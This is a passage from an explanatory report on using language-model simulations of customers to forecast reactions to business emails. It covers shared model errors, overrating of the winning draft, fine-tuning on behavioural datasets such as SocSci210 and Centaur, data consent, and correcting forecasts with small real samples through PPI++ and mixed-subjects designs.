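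The best method first created varied personas and then expanded them into a larger sample. Its synthetic results passed 86% of the consistency checks between waves, compared with 87% for people. Generating all the respondents from one simple prompt scored only 59%. But in nearly all the synthetic conditions, average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 on a scale where 1 is best, so a forecast that stays the same from run to run may be repeating the same mistake.

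### When the agent's own model plays the customers

The agent's plan and its simulated audience can share an error too. Suppose the agent's model overestimates how much customers enjoy a cheerful tone. The agent opens the price email with "Exciting news about your plan!", and the simulated customers like it because they come from the same model.

Suppose 10% of the emails the agent plans would offend customers. If an independent check misses 20% of these, 2% of all the planned emails are offensive and slip through. If the check misses 70% because it shares the planner's blind spot, 7% do. Here is what happens to 1,000 planned emails if the check never rejects a harmless one:

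| | Independent check | Check with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive emails planned | 100 | 100 |
| Offensive emails approved | 20 | 70 |
| All emails approved | 920 | 970 |
| Offensive share of approved emails | 2.2% | 7.2% |

The agent can't solve this by writing new drafts until one passes. Each new draft has the same chance of being offensive and passing anyway, so 7.2% of the drafts it accepts will still be offensive.

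Running the check again helps only if the second check makes different mistakes. A second independent check would reduce the 2% to 0.4%. But if the model missed 70 emails because it doesn't recognise what is offensive about them, it will probably miss most of them again.

The check could catch 80% of the mistakes in emails written by other people but only 30% of the agent's own. A business that tests the check only on other people's emails may not notice this difference, so it should also test emails that this agent wrote and real customers complained about.

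### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model for the simulation might not remove the blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

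On some subjects the overlap is even larger. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

These percentages don't apply directly to forecasts of people's reactions. Multiple-choice questions often include a plausible wrong answer that leads models to make the same mistake, while a cancellation forecast can be wrong by any amount in either direction.

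Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well people's résumés fitted various jobs, a task closer to forecasting because it requires judgement. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings used as the standard, since an unusual human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

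The closest evidence on forecasting reactions comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). Four models predicted how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. Each model came closer to the average rating than at least 96% of the 555 human participants did. This comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average.

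Even so, the models' errors correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. For example, people rated kissing at the movies 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 9, while the four models predicted between 6.1 and 7.5. By the formula for effective sample size, the average correlation of 0.49 makes the four models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

This result probably applies fairly well to whether customers will find an email rude. It is less useful for predicting who will cancel, because people may disapprove of it and still stay.

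Models can also share errors about how much people disagree. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, then compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. The models matched the human split only about as closely as 1.5 randomly chosen people would. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, they matched it as closely as between 2.3 and 3.75 people would.

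Judging whether a comment is toxic resembles judging whether an email is offensive, so this result is a serious reason for caution about counting models' votes. But each model gave only one label per comment, and an agent that instead asks each model what percentage of people would object could do much better.

Shared errors distort the choice between the two drafts only when they favour one of them. For example, a model that overestimates how much explanations calm people down will overrate the draft that explains more.

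### A preference for model-written text

Models that grade writing often favour text similar to their own. *Great Models Think Alike* found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Some of this preference comes from shared mistakes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a judge would mark a wrong answer as correct if it had given the same answer itself.

The preference extends beyond a model's own writing. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes research in which judges gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Simulating the customers with a different company's model may therefore leave this bias in place.

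It is less clear how much this affects simulated reactions, because judging which text is better is a different task from simulating whether a customer would cancel. If the preference carries over, it will make little difference when the agent wrote all the drafts, because it will favour them about equally. It will matter more when the agent compares its own draft with an employee's.

The agent can test for this by rewording the employee's draft while keeping the same facts in the same order. If the forecast cancellations fall sharply, the simulation is probably giving too much weight to style, since most customers care more about the price.

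### Why the winning draft looks too good

Suppose the agent writes ten drafts and picks the one with the lowest forecast cancellation rate, but all ten would actually lose 5% of customers. The forecasts are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of the ten forecasts will be about 1.5 points too low on average, so the chosen draft will appear to lose only about 3.5%.

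The business would expect this draft to keep 300 more customers than an average one, worth $3,600 a month, but the draft would keep no more than the others. The exaggeration grows with the number of drafts, from about 0.6 standard deviations for the better of two to about 2.5 for the best of a hundred.

Choosing the best forecast does help when the drafts really differ, though by less than it appears. Suppose the true cancellation rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the forecast errors still have one of 1 point. The winner of ten will look about 1.7 points better than the average draft and really be about 0.3 points better. The formula for the real share of the apparent advantage is:

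variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of errors) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%

The agent can reduce the exaggeration by testing the winner again with fresh personas. If half the error variance is noise from the choice of personas and replies, the new forecast for the winner of ten equally good drafts will be only about 0.8 points too low. The rest remains because the same model misjudges the same draft again.

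The same problem arises when an agent revises one email twenty times and keeps whichever version the simulated customers like best, because it is choosing among twenty drafts even if it never compares them side by side. Each round may also fit the email more closely to the simulated customers' peculiarities, such as a liking for long explanations.

### Reducing shared errors

#### Using another model family

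*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with models checking one another's answers. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families, and least when a model checked itself. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted wrong answers.

But these problems had correct answers, and checking helped most in maths and logic. A completed Sudoku, for instance, is much easier to check than to solve. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Forecasting whether an email will offend people is more like a factual question, so a model from another family will probably help less than it does in maths.

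Results are mixed on whether using models from different families reduces shared errors in judgement tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes were worth only about two independent ones, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Using different families helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

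Verasight also combined a GPT model with a Claude model and found that the overall error barely changed. It concluded that the models share biases. Another possible reason is that more than half of the total error, by Verasight's estimate, came from the attitudes it had predicted for each simulated person, and changing the language model would not correct those attitudes.

If two equally accurate models have errors that correlate at 0.49, as in the study of social norms, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 14%, compared with 29% if their errors were unrelated. A second model is therefore worth using if it costs little to run, but the agent should choose it by comparing both models' errors on past cases. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the most accurate models in a panel with less accurate but less similar ones could make the panel more varied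 and slightly more accurate.

A second model is also useful because errors are more common when models disagree. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if the models were independent. When at least one disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. An agent therefore has good reason to ask a person when two models disagree about an email, but should be only slightly more confident when they agree.

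#### Hiding the planner's reasoning

The simulated customers should see the email and what a real customer would know, but not the agent's reasons for writing it. If they read that the second paragraph is there "to reassure long-standing customers", they may act reassured.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a similar idea by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A model then reviewed each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a new session. The score combined how many errors the model found with how many of its alerts were correct:

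| Type of review | Score |
|---|---|
| One review in the same session | 27.1% |
| A second review in the same session | 21.7% |
| A review in a new session | 28.6% |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

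Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether a new session helps a model notice its own blind spots. A new session probably doesn't help much with those, since the model still has the same training. Hiding the reasoning from the simulated customers is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and puts them in the same position as real customers.

#### Adding outside data

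Real customers don't share the model's errors, so asking even a few of them can add more information than simulating thousands more personas. In the example with ρ = 0.1, going from 1,000 personas to 10,000 raises the effective sample size from 9.9 to 10.0. If the business instead asks ten randomly chosen customers and gives their average score the same weight as the simulated average, the effective sample size rises to about 20, assuming the customers' anger scores also have a standard deviation of about 1 point.

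Records of past reactions can help in the same way, as long as the agent hasn't already used them to write the email or build the personas. If complaints after the last price rise came mostly from customers who had just paid for a year, and the simulation forecasts none from that group, the agent should investigate the mismatch before sending either draft. A second model might have missed the same group. Even a short conversation with support staff could reveal something no model can know from its training, such as a billing error last week that has left many customers expecting a refund.

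## Training a model on records of human responses

The business can also use its records to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case people's real responses. Unlike a persona, which changes only the model's input, fine-tuning changes how the model responds to any input.

### What each kind of training rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains a description of a person, what that person saw, and what they did. The model gives a probability to every possible response, and training reduces this penalty:

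penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the person's actual response)

Suppose 100 subscribers share the same description, and six of them cancelled after the last price rise. The average penalty depends on how likely the model thinks a cancellation is:

| Model's probability of cancelling | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29 |
| 6% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.31 |

The penalty is lowest when the model's probability equals the real share, so the model learns to account for the six cancellations. If training instead gave the model a point for each correct guess, it would score highest by always predicting that people stay. Training on individual choices can therefore restore variety that an assistant model has lost.

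The business could also train the model to match how a group's answers were split, such as the percentages of new customers who accepted, complained and cancelled. If the model sees only the group's description, this is mathematically the same as training on the members' individual answers, but the business needs only a table of percentages.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) used this approach with SubPOP, a dataset of answers to 3,362 opinion-poll questions. Training reduced the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. This distance is how far answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If a fifth of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 have to move by one point, which is a quarter of the scale, the distance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

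With reinforcement learning, the model writes whole replies and training rewards the ones that seem most human. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a small model called DITTO like this:

1. The model writes a reply as the simulated person.
2. A second language model, the judge, scores the reply and explains what is wrong with it, for instance that the customer is too polite.
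3. The model tries again with this criticism in its prompt.
4. Training makes replies that scored above the average for the same prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

After training, the model no longer needs the criticism. Its average score on ten tests rose from 0.533 to 0.726. A model trained on scores without criticism reached 0.678, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.663. The tests included playing characters from novels and imitating pupils' mistakes in maths.

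But when a language model is the judge, training rewards whatever it classifies as human, including any mistakes it shares with the agent. None of the ten tests measures how many people will accept an offer or leave. Sounding human in some tests also doesn't guarantee success in others, since specialised user simulators scored low in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test.

### A model trained on 210 experiments

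*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest attempt to train a model on social science data. The experiments came from TESS, an American programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples. An AI agent tried to convert the files from 321 studies into text giving the participants' demographics, what they saw and how they answered. It succeeded with 210 studies, which make up SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants.

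The researchers trained models on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. They called the trained models Socrates.

| | Distance from human answers (lower is better) | Accuracy on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading answers evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o shown five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2 |
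| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 | 69.5 |

Kolluri and colleagues report in their conference abstract that training improved a Qwen model's match with the distributions of human responses by 36%, making it 15% better than GPT-4o's. Their preprint, which contains the scores in the table, gives 26% and 13%. Either way, the starting point was poor, because before this training the Qwen model matched people no better than an even spread of answers did.

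Accuracy on individuals probably fell because the trained model guessed near the middle of the scale less often. The standard deviation of answers was 0.192 for people, 0.195 for a Llama model trained in the same way, and 0.154 for GPT-4o, which had no such training. The dispersion ratio, which divides a model's standard deviation by people's, was 1.02 for the Llama model and 0.80 for GPT-4o.

Another method predicted individuals' responses better. It paired people who had seen the same thing but answered differently, and trained the model to prefer each person's own answer to the other person's. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 74.0 but reduced the distance only to 0.181. A business that wants to forecast the total number of cancellations should start with supervised fine-tuning, while one that makes personal offers might prefer the paired method.

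#### New versions of a familiar experiment

Kolluri and colleagues also trained a Llama model on three-quarters of the conditions in their experiments and tested it on the rest. A condition is a version of the experiment that participants might see, such as one of several messages about the economy. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. When they held out some of the questions instead of conditions, it fell by 49%.

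The 71% looks far better than the result for new studies, but the test is much easier because the model has already seen how people answered the same question after reading other messages. If most messages shift opinion by only a few points, a model could do well by repeating those answers. The paper doesn't compare its models with this simple method. It also doesn't measure whether they predicted the differences between conditions, which the business needs to know to choose between drafts A and B.

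#### Differences between groups

Training improved the match with human answers by an average of 28.5% across demographic groups. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups shrank by 10.6% overall, which Kolluri and colleagues describe as a reduction in bias.

The gap didn't shrink in every category. Among income groups, it grew from 0.123 to 0.157, because the match improved most for people with household incomes below $5,000, whom the model had already matched best. A business that cares about a particular group should check the error for that group, since the overall gap can shrink while that group falls further behind the others.

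### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on psychology experiments in which people make many choices in a row. They converted 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, into a text dataset called Psych-101 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on it. The original weights stayed fixed, and they trained only a small set of added weights equal to 0.15% of the model's size. They computed the training loss only on people's choices, so Centaur wasn't trained to predict the instructions.

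The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The average penalty fell from 0.58 to 0.44, so the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56% to 64%. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment.

Centaur outperformed the original Llama model on three tasks outside its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a familiar two-option game, and the third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers deliberately left out of the training data.

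#### Does it read the question?

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts a person's next choice after seeing their earlier choices in the same session. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could predict many of them without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu raised this problem in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

Liu and Ding tested Centaur on four tasks in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), with the instructions either removed or replaced by an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four, although a model that followed the order would have chosen J every time. When it saw only the earlier choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. But it always did best with the full, correct text, so it was using some of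 that information.

A customer who stayed after nine emails will probably stay after the tenth, and a model can predict that without using the text of the tenth email. This kind of shortcut would be a serious fault in a reaction check, because the model would score well on past records but give drafts A and B the same forecast.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic text, but kept the format and the earlier choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, which is strong evidence that the models use the content of the tasks and don't rely only on past choices.

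All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models had a clear advantage on unfamiliar ones.

Other critics accept the predictions but deny that Centaur models the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would fit almost any data with statistical regularities and proposes no mechanism of thought. According to Science (2025), sceptics also pointed out that it could recall more digits and react faster than people can. An agent can use an accurate forecast without a theory of the mind, but a simulated customer with a superhuman memory might remember the date of a price rise that real customers would forget.

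#### The response from Centaur's developers

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's criticism before the article was published. But some experiments in the developers' original paper are relevant to it. In these, Centaur played whole sessions using only its own earlier choices, so it had no human choices to copy. In a task of choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8, with almost the same spread.

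In their later study of post-training, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks and found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than the average loss they measured from turning base models into assistants. So Centaur learned something that carries over to new tasks, but this result doesn't show how much of its accuracy on the original tasks came from shortcuts.

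### Four ways for a test to be new

A claim that a trained model "generalises" can mean several things, and some are much harder to achieve than others:

| What is new | Evidence | Equivalent for the subscription business |
|---|---|---|
| People | Centaur's penalty fell from 0.58 to 0.44 | Predicting how other customers reacted to an email in the training data |
| Questions | Distance fell by 49% for Kolluri and colleagues | Predicting complaints about an email when the training data includes only cancellations |
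| Studies | Distance fell by 26% in the preprint, and only three of Oh and Gobet's fourteen models beat the best untrained one | Predicting reactions to an email unlike any in the training data |
| Time or country | Kolluri and colleagues tested only on Americans and did not separate earlier from later studies | Predicting next year's reactions, or reactions in a new market |

Forecasting responses to an agent's new action is usually like predicting the results of a new study at a new time. Nobody has received either draft of the price email, and customers will read the one that is sent after the records end. If the business had already sent draft A to a few hundred people, forecasting responses to draft B would be more like predicting a new condition in a familiar experiment, and the business could expect a more accurate forecast.

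In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) warns that fine-tuning may produce a specialised mimic that fails in new situations. Good results on new people can't rule this out, because those people are reacting to situations that the model saw in training.

### Training on the company's own emails

Suppose the business has sent 40 emails to all 20,000 subscribers and recorded what each person did. That gives 800,000 recorded responses, but only 40 examples of how an email's content affects people. Adding more customers won't make up for having so few different emails. Kolluri and colleagues found that the benefit of adding participants levelled off at about 10% of those available, and Oh and Gobet found that each doubling of their data helped less than the one before.

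#### Holding out whole campaigns

If the business tests the model on a random tenth of its 800,000 examples, the result will probably look too good. Say an apology for an outage lost 3% of customers and a newsletter lost 0.2%. Both emails would appear in the training and test data, so a model that had memorised these two rates would score well even if it couldn't predict how customers would react to a new email.

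The business should instead hold out whole campaigns, including their reminders and follow-ups. It could train on the oldest 30, use the next five to choose between training methods, and test the winner once on the latest five. The model's input for each email should include only what the business knew on the day it sent that email. The test is more useful if the latest five include the last price rise, which is the closest match to the new email. After the test, the business can train a final version on all 40.

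Five campaigns is a small sample, so the business should look at each one separately. If each campaign compared two drafts, random guessing would pick the better draft in at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

The business should also copy Oh and Gobet's test by replacing the text of each held-out email with "The customer receives an email". If the forecasts stay just as accurate, the model is relying on the customers' histories, so it can't help the business choose between drafts.

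#### Who received what, and why

Company records can mislead a model about the effect of an offer, because the company chose who received it. If the business offered a free month only to people who had asked to cancel, 70% of them might still leave, compared with 1% of other customers. A model trained on these records might then predict that free months make people more likely to leave. In the experiments behind SocSci210, researchers randomly chose which version each person saw, so differences in the answers reflect the versions themselves.

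Past A/B tests are therefore the most valuable records for training. For other emails, the business should include the reason each person received the message, but this helps only if it recorded everything that influenced the choice.

#### When customers or prices change

Some changes in the customer base don't require retraining the model. Suppose 4% of long-standing customers and 12% of new ones cancel after a price rise. If new customers go from 20% to 50% of the total, the forecast cancellation rate rises from 5.6% to 8%, and the agent only has to update the mix of personas. But if the new customers came through a discount site and behave unlike anyone in the records, the model needs data on them.

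A change in price can be harder to handle. If the business has only raised its price from $8 to $9 and then to $10, it has no record of how anyone reacts to a $2 rise. The model has to extrapolate, and good results on the earlier rises don't show that it can. A competitor's price cut could make the old records misleading even for another $1 rise. The business should then rely less on the old test results until it has new ones, and it may be able to adjust the forecasts with a few fresh responses instead of retraining the model.

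#### Whether to train at all

With only 40 emails, the business should first try putting relevant records in a current model's prompt. In the study by Kolluri and colleagues, showing GPT-4o five people's answers to a similar question reduced the distance from 0.174 to 0.161, more than halfway to the trained Qwen model's 0.151. Prompting also requires no training and lets the business switch to a better model at any time. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it clearly beats prompting on the held-out campaigns.

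### Consent and privacy

SocSci210 and Psych-101 both use publicly available data from earlier experiments. Kolluri and colleagues say the experiments they used complied with ethical and privacy standards, and the Centaur paper says the original studies obtained ethics approval where required. Still, the participants may not have expected a model to learn to imitate their answers.

The company's customers have agreed to even less. A subscriber who told the support desk about losing a job wanted help with a bill. A model trained on that message might later repeat parts of it while simulating another customer. The company can reduce this risk by training on what people did, such as "complained" or "cancelled", and not what they wrote. Training on percentages for large groups reveals even less, but it loses the details that distinguish one customer from another.

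The company should tell customers about this use of their data and let them refuse. The people who refuse may be the ones who trust the company least, so a model trained on everyone else could underestimate customers' anger. Comparing its forecasts with the total number of complaints would help reveal this error.

Deleting a customer's record from the database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The business should keep a list of the records used to train each version of the model, so that it can train a new version without the deleted ones. Madden expects that fine-tuning a model on one person's data may become feasible for participants who consent. The purchasing manager would have to agree to a model that predicts how they negotiate, which they have good reason to refuse.

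## Correcting a simulation with a small sample of real people

The business can also leave the model unchanged and correct its forecasts using answers from a few hundred real customers. Unlike improving the personas or adding more, this can produce a forecast with a trustworthy margin of error.

### Two ways to justify a simulated result

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In the heuristic approach, researchers improve the prompts, personas or training until the simulation matches people on cases where human answers exist. They then treat simulated people as interchangeable with real ones on related cases. In statistical calibration, researchers treat the simulation as a flawed measurement. They compare simulated answers with some real ones, estimate the error and correct for it.

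The heuristic approach is good enough for exploration, such as finding a confusing sentence or choosing which drafts to test on people. It can't support a firm claim about how real customers will react, because nothing guarantees that a simulation that matched old cases will match a new one. Statistical calibration can support such a claim if its assumptions hold, even when the model is inaccurate.

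Even a highly accurate model needs correction. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on artificial data in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When the researchers used its labels in a regression, the result was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

This can happen when the errors depend on which option is being simulated, for instance if a model overestimates anger about draft A and underestimates it about draft B.

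### Learning how real outcomes follow simulated ones

Medical researchers sometimes measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify treat a simulated answer as a surrogate for a real one. They start with past cases that have both, and learn the average real outcome for each combination of a person's description x and simulated answer y\*:

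μ(x, y\*) = average real outcome, given x and y\*

To forecast a new choice between two drafts, the agent simulates both, converts every simulated answer with μ, and subtracts:

effect = average of μ(X, Y\*) for draft B − average of μ(X, Y\*) for draft A

Hut and Masoero's correction of click forecasts was a simple version of this. The simulated answers can be on the wrong scale, because μ converts them to the right one. But the method needs two assumptions. Below, Y is the real outcome, W is the draft, P marks whether a case comes from the human data or the new simulation, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

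Surrogacy: Y ⊥ W | X, Y\*

The correction assumes that if we know a customer's description and simulated answer, also knowing which draft they received doesn't help predict what they will really do. This assumption fails if draft B's extra paragraph makes real customers stop reading before they reach the starting date, while simulated customers read to the end. Two similar customers could then have the same simulated risk of cancelling but different real risks because they received different drafts.

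Comparability: Y ⊥ P | X, Y\*

The relation between simulated and real answers must be the same in the new situation as in the old data. Suppose customers with a simulated risk of 10% used to cancel 4% of the time. If a competitor has since halved its price, they might now cancel 8% of the time, but the forecast based on the old relation would still be 4%. The old data must also include simulated answers similar to the new ones, or there is no data from which to estimate the relation.

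#### The Upworthy headlines

Persson and colleagues tried this on 417 old headline tests from Upworthy, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times, averaged the predictions, and corrected the averages using the real click rates from other tests.

| | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the real effect |
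|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Uncorrected predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Corrected with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Corrected with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Boosted trees and random forests probably did better than a straight line because they can learn curved relationships. Persson and colleagues say that these two methods close the gap, meaning the remaining difference is small enough to be chance. But the corrected effects are still about a third smaller than the real effect, and 417 tests are too few to tell whether that is due to chance or a remaining bias.

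Averaging several predictions matters because random variation in the simulated answers makes the learned relation too flat. For a straight-line correction, the share of the effect that survives is:

share = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

K is the number of predictions per case. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, one prediction preserves 25% of the effect and ten preserve 77%. On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few predictions.

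No standard multiplier could replace the human data, because these forecasts were too small while GPT-4's forecasts for survey experiments were about twice the real size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* found that the size of simulated effects also varied between models. A correction therefore applies only to the model, prompt and outcome used to estimate it, and the business has to estimate it again after switching to a newer model.

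### Correcting an average with 200 customers

Another method uses real reactions to the new email itself. Suppose the agent simulates all 20,000 customers reading draft A, and their anger averages 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The business then shows the draft to 200 randomly chosen customers and asks how angry it makes them. They average 3.1, but their simulated copies average only 2.5. The simulation is 0.6 too low for these customers, so the agent adds 0.6 to the overall average:

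2.4 + (3.1 − 2.5) = 3.0

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. It removes any error that all the personas share. If the model had scored every customer a full point lower, the corrected average would still be 3.0.

The simulation only corrects for luck in which 200 customers were surveyed. Their simulated copies are 0.1 points angrier than the average copy, which suggests that these customers are slightly angrier than most. The estimate therefore falls from 3.1, the survey average, to 3.0.

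#### When the 200 alone do as well

Such a correction helps only if the simulation can tell angrier customers from calmer ones. Let ρ be the correlation between customers' simulated and real scores. As in an earlier example, suppose the real scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the simulated ones 0.6. The uncertainty now depends on how much the errors vary:

variance of (real − simulated) = 1² + 0.6² − 2 × ρ × 1 × 0.6

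This is below 1, the variance of the real scores, only if ρ is above 0.3. With a lower correlation, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the 200 answers alone.

An improved version called PPI++ gives the simulated scores a weight, λ:

estimate = 3.1 − λ × (2.5 − 2.4)

The agent estimates the λ that makes the result most precise. If the simulated scores turn out to be useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays at about 3.1. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is this fraction of what the survey alone would give:

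1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here n is the number of real customers and N the number of simulated ones. For 200 and 20,000, this gives:

| Correlation between simulated and real scores | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of real customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.139 | 200 |
| 0.2 | ±0.136 | 208 |
| 0.6 | ±0.111 | 311 |
| 0.9 | ±0.062 | 1,010 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they simulated. Simulating all 20,000 customers with twins like these would add as much information as interviewing eight more people. The best twins that Kinzinger and Hartmann built had a correlation of 0.59, and using twins like those would add as much information as about 100 more interviews. Simulating a million customers instead of 20,000 would add hardly any more information in either case.

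In a very small sample, even PPI++ can make the estimate less accurate, because the agent has to estimate λ from the same few people. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the human answers alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 customers but 0.24 for 20, so a business that asks only 20 people should ignore twins with a correlation of 0.2.

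The gains in practice have mostly been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the human sample as informative as one of at most 11,275. The gain was at most 14% in another study, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys.

Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) report larger reductions in sample size in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*. They built personas from people's past ratings of films, jokes, songs or books and used them to predict those people's ratings of new ones. PPI++ and a version that also allows for curved relationships reduced the number of people needed to compare two items by up to 30%. These personas may have helped more because they contained past ratings, the same kind of behaviour the researchers were predicting.

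But a business with such records may not need a language model to use them. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes one application, on a technology platform, in which a language model's predictions from users' past activity added little beyond each user's earlier value of the outcome. The subscription business could use last year's complaints in the formula instead of the simulated scores, and check whether the model's scores improve on them.

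*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related comparison, which counts how many people's records an ordinary prediction method needs to match the language model's accuracy. If the number is 150, the business could train that method on its 200 survey answers and skip the simulation.

#### What the 200 have to be

The 200 customers must be a random sample, or the business must be able to weight them to resemble one. If it invites 2,000 people and only the 200 most annoyed reply, the correction will make all 20,000 look annoyed. The agent also must not have used the 200 answers to build the personas or train the model, because the simulation would then look more accurate than it is.

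The survey has to measure what the business wants to forecast. Asking customers whether they would cancel only corrects a forecast of what they say, and some who threaten to leave will stay. The business could instead send the email to 200 customers and count how many cancel, but a cancellation rate of 4% would mean only about eight cancellations and a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. Public posts are even rarer, so a sample of 200 would provide almost no information about them.

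### Experiments with real and simulated participants

To choose between the drafts, the business needs to know how differently people respond to them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes experiments that combine real and simulated participants. The researchers randomly assign the real participants to the two versions, and a model predicts the response of every participant, real or simulated. The real responses keep the estimated effect unbiased. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, but poor ones can make it less precise.

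One of their estimators asks the model about both versions for each simulated person. Suppose the business sends draft A to 200 customers and draft B to another 200:

| | Real anger | Simulated anger | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who got draft A | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Customers who got draft B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Among all the other customers, the simulation predicts that draft B lowers anger by 1.0. The corrected effect is:

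−1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.5

Draft B calms people down, but only half as much as the simulation predicted. The simulation underestimated anger after both drafts, but more so after draft B, so correcting both estimates by the same amount would have left the difference between them wrong.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide by the package's developers, gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best plan uses 970 real people and 7,500 simulated ones, so about 97% of the money goes to people. The result is as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 real people and no simulated ones.

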